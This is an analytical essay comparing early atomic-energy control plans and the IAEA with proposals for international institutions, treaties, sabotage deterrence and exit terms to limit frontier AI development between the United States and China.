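In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company, chaired the group, and its only physicist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work, but by March they had unanimously concluded that inspection alone would fail. They presented this conclusion in *A Report on the International Control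 of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

Making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve nearly the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. A single uranium separation plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists. Few good engineers would want this job. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, and wouldn't know to look for a factory that worked on a principle new to them.

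The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own everything dangerous, including the uranium mines, the plants that made bomb material, and research on explosives. States and companies could run the rest under licence. Any national uranium mine would be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors could prove a violation just by showing that the mine existed. The scheme depended on uranium being indispensable for atomic energy. The consultants wrote that protection would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy might soon come from clay or iron.

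They did not expect the Authority to defend its plants against the host country. As a last safeguard, they wanted the plants spread among countries to keep a "strategic balance", so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would have plants of their own.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to a UN commission on 14 June, kept the Authority and added punishment for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block a punishment, but Baruch wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that a state might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, which left little time for debate.

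The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over all its know-how only once the controls and punishments were working. But one of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium.

### Two plans in the wrong order

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. According to a cable sent home that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), he wanted a convention against making, keeping or using atomic weapons, with all stocks destroyed within three months. A committee would consider policing and sanctions, but the United States would have had to disarm before anyone had designed the inspections.

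Moscow had as much reason to dislike the order of steps in the American plan. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have stopped after the survey, having given up little. The survey formally covered every country, but a country that already had bombs would have lost much less from it.

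The commission approved the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko objected to losing the veto, according to a newspaper report reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, dates the vote to 31 December and says the Soviet Union abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Moscow could have held both objections, and it could still veto the plan in the Security Council.

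Historians also give deeper reasons. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from November 1946 in which Stalin approved an offer of special inspection bodies. The offer was less of a concession than it sounds, because the bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system and his foreign minister had suggested them after American criticism that the Soviet proposals lacked any control. In Washington, many officials expected to keep the monopoly for years and thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe. Stalin would probably have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to his country's survival.

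Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think better diplomacy probably would not have saved the plan, but that it might have survived if Stalin had died in 1945 or the two sides had been roughly equal in military power. If so, the episode is weak evidence that rivals will always reject an authority, since Stalin would probably have refused a milder agreement too. The quarrel over who would go first is more instructive. It was so bitter because only one side had the weapon, whereas the United States and China are much closer in AI.

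### Inspectors who can't force a door

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites but owns no mines or bomb plants. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), it reports to a board of 35 countries, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions, and its permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

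Most inspections take place under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which binds its members unequally. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons and promise only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. All other members must renounce nuclear weapons and let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material, and in return they get help with civilian nuclear energy. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

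A member consents to inspections once, when it joins, and must then give inspectors access even if it later objects. The IAEA is therefore partway between an ordinary treaty and an international authority. But it cannot force a member to let inspectors in. In 1993 it demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

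Iran has kept inspectors away from the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. In October 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran replied that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). A week later, the United States and three European powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

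Even if Grossi is right about the law, Iran may still have reason to fear that inspectors' findings would help someone plan the next attack. The agency reports to a board that includes the United States. The neutral monitor that Coe and Vaynman suggested would help only if the inspected state believed that nothing beyond the verdict would leak.

The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has a stronger formal power. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, and the accused state may not refuse, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

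### Can two countries do it alone?

The United States and the Soviet Union supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither wanted more nuclear powers. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison saw a similar opportunity for AI. They argued that only the United States and China could train the most advanced models, which gave the two countries a brief chance to set limits together.

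How long a two-country cap on training could last depends on how far behind everyone else is. If the best developers elsewhere are 18 months behind and keep improving at the leaders' old pace, they would catch up in 18 months. The United States and China would then have to bring them in, slow them down or drop the cap. Restricting chips would delay this, but the most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, whose factories use Dutch machines, so third countries have to take part early, if only as suppliers. They might resent a rule that let two countries train models forbidden to everyone else, as India resented the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and would probably want access to chips or models in exchange for taking part.

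Companies pose an easier legal problem, because each state could take responsibility for its own companies, as under the Outer Space Treaty. But each government would have to trust its rival to police companies that the rival also wants to succeed. An outside body could audit the national regulators instead of the companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, already does this for aviation safety, though it has no power to ground an airline.

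### The case for a stronger body

Supporters of a stronger body can argue, as Baruch did about the bomb, that a warning would leave too little time for debate. He thought even a year was too short. A large data centre could finish a forbidden training run within two weeks, and someone could copy the model the same day. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, more than four years after the country's secret nuclear work became public in August 2002. If the danger is real, a body that needs permission at every step will act years too late.

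The Acheson-Lilienthal argument about expertise also applies to AI. A limit that fits today's methods will soon be too loose, and if the parties have to negotiate every revision, each will hold out for the limit that suits its own companies. An agency with its own researchers could notice when a new training method had made the limit ineffective and lower it by a formula the parties had accepted in advance. It could also see secrets that neither rival would show the other. And if a badly controlled AI could kill people everywhere, even countries that will never build one have a claim to some say over those that do.

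*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes basing such institutions on control of chips. National rules would come first, and an International AI Agency would monitor and harmonize them. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would turn today's export controls into a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty requiring developers above a compute threshold to accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits, so this plan needs fewer new institutions.

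Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would go furthest. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. It would track chips to check compliance and leave existing AI applications in use. Since nobody could be sure when superintelligence was near, they argue in effect for stopping well short of it. If their estimate of the danger is right, losing some sovereignty would matter little by comparison. Most objections to their plan rest on doubts about that estimate.

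The comparison of chips with uranium is the weak point in all of these plans. Like uranium, chips come from few places, but better algorithms keep reducing the number needed for a given ability. The consultants of 1946 could rule out bombs made of clay or iron, but nobody can give a similar assurance that a dangerous model will always need a large data centre.

### The case against

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. Because the United States leads in AI, an international authority that did not include it would have little to control.

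Kissinger and Allison object that a global body would require the leading states to subordinate their sovereignty to it, and that such proposals failed in the nuclear age. They claim that no great power has ever given up a new technology if it feared a competitor might use it to threaten its survival. The orbital ban is not a counterexample, because it left both sides free to develop the weapon and neither thought its survival was at stake. They also think AI is advancing too fast for lengthy negotiations. The atomic agency that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 opened in 1957, and the treaty that gave it most of its present work was not ready until 1968.

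A body strong enough to stop any government from training a dangerous model would itself be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. If it could switch off the world's AI chips, whoever controlled it could cripple an economy. If it ran the only frontier project, its staff would have the best models in the world. Spreading copies of those models among several countries, as the consultants wanted to do with atomic plants, would keep a balance if one government openly seized its copy. But a spy could steal a model without anyone noticing, which isn't possible with a uranium plant.

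Yet Kissinger and Allison end by calling for an agency comparable to the IAEA in the longer run. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the IAEA can't command its members. People who want an "IAEA for AI" and people who reject a world government for AI are often talking about different institutions. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) counts 49 proposals for new bodies and sorts them into seven models. The Carnegie Endowment expects a patchwork of overlapping agencies rather than a single one.

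The newer proposals and bodies are weaker still. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and share technology with poorer countries. It would be a forum with no power to inspect or punish. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and assess the evidence, and the General Assembly told them not to prescribe policy. The panel could help governments agree on how large a risk is, which matters for setting a cap, but no state has to act on its findings.

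### What the parties could do to each other

Without an authority, the parties have to punish violations themselves, as in the repeated game. Under a training cap, each country could credibly threaten to resume training, since both would still have their data centres and companies eager to start again. But this threat would not deter a cheater with a decisive lead.

The United States could also cut off China's supply of chips, but this would work slowly because China would keep the chips it already has. A penalty also has to stop when the other side complies, and Washington already withholds its most advanced chips from China. To reward compliance, it would have to loosen those restrictions, which many in Washington oppose. China has similar leverage over rare earths, metals that much high-tech manufacturing needs, and it restricted their export in 2025. If both sides used this leverage,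 every AI dispute would become a trade dispute.

Sabotage is a much more dangerous form of enforcement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues described a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises it as deterrence in which rivals answer any aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They might hack a training run or, in the worst case, bomb the data centre. Supporters can argue that governments afraid of a rival's AI will consider sabotage with or without a treaty, and that the threat of it might make inspections look attractive.

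The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the timing differs. A country with missiles hidden in submarines can wait until someone attacks it and still retaliate. Sabotage has to come before the rival's model is finished, so a government that isn't sure how close the rival is has a reason to strike early.

Suppose a government rates the harm from a decisive defeat in AI at 100 and the harm from launching a strike, including retaliation, at 20. It gains by striking once it thinks the rival's project has more than a one in five chance of bringing that defeat. If it always struck at just over one in five, about four out of five of the projects it attacked would not have led to defeat. If it rated the harm from defeat at 1,000, the threshold would fall to one in fifty. A government that fears defeat more will therefore attack on weaker evidence, and in this case the state it attacks would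 have nuclear weapons.

Sabotage can also destroy the information an agreement depends on. The strikes on Iran damaged its nuclear sites, and inspectors have not been inside them since. A state that expected attacks on its data centres would want to hide them, spread them out or put them underground, any of which would make a cap on training harder to verify.

### Leaving an agreement

Few proposals for limiting AI explain how the limits would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI: Objectives and Exit* (Finke, 2026) surveys earlier treaties, from the 1922 naval limits to the Paris climate agreement. None of them sets out a test for deciding that its purpose has been achieved. Their exit terms mostly cover members that want to leave before then.

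Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to cap training compute and that nobody can force them to comply. A condition for raising the cap should track the danger, be easy to check, leave states enough freedom and have worked before. No candidate meets all four criteria. A fixed end date is easy to check but isn't tied to safety, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. A record free of AI accidents is weak evidence of safety, because more powerful models might behave differently, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose. A panel of experts might judge the danger better, but governments may not accept its verdict. The draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets several conditions, including a consensus that methods of controlling superintelligence work.

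Finke recommends a five-year agreement. A new organisation would spend that time working out the conditions for relaxing the cap, but the members would have to approve them, which keeps the decision with the states. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A single government could wreck the plan by rejecting every proposal, so Finke suggests that the approval of some members might be enough. A fixed term also lets a government end the agreement by waiting, as happened with New START.

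A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to train at the cap, it might catch up with a member that had to wait longer than that to leave. Four months' notice of another member's withdrawal is probably enough, because rivals with their own data centres could restart training within days of its departure. A country without data centres would get little protection from any notice period.

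If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. But that treaty is a poor model for an agreement with no exit, because it let members leave after a minimum term. Japan gave notice in 1934, so the limits ended in 1936. The United States never tried a no-exit agreement with Moscow over nuclear arms and is unlikely to try one with China over AI.

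### The least that each limit needs

The launch rule, incident notice and the training cap need very different amounts of machinery.

| Limit | Least institution | Who responds to a violation | What would require more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch rule | None, since two public promises are enough | Each government, by relying on its own precautions | Little, because inspectors could hardly check it |
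| Incident notice | A staffed contact point in each capital and a shared list of what to report | Each government, by sharing less | Many more members, who might want a common office to pass on reports |
| Training cap for two countries | A joint commission, inspectors from both sides and the help of chip-making countries | The other party, by resuming training or withholding chips | Other countries catching up |
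| Training cap for many countries | An agency like the IAEA that inspects and reports | The members, alone or together | A model so dangerous that one violation would be a catastrophe |

The joint commission could resemble the one under New START, but with more technical staff and more frequent meetings, because a limit on computing becomes outdated much faster than counting rules for missiles. It could propose a new cap every few months, and the old one would stay in force until both governments agreed to the change. That default would favour whichever side gained most from better algorithms, so the parties might prefer a cap that fell automatically unless both voted to keep it.

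An authority that owns the technology would be necessary only if governments decided that frontier AI was too dangerous for any country to build alone and too valuable to give up. The consultants of 1946 reached that conclusion about atomic energy. The United States and China would both have to reach it about AI at roughly the same time, and then agree on who would run the authority's laboratory.
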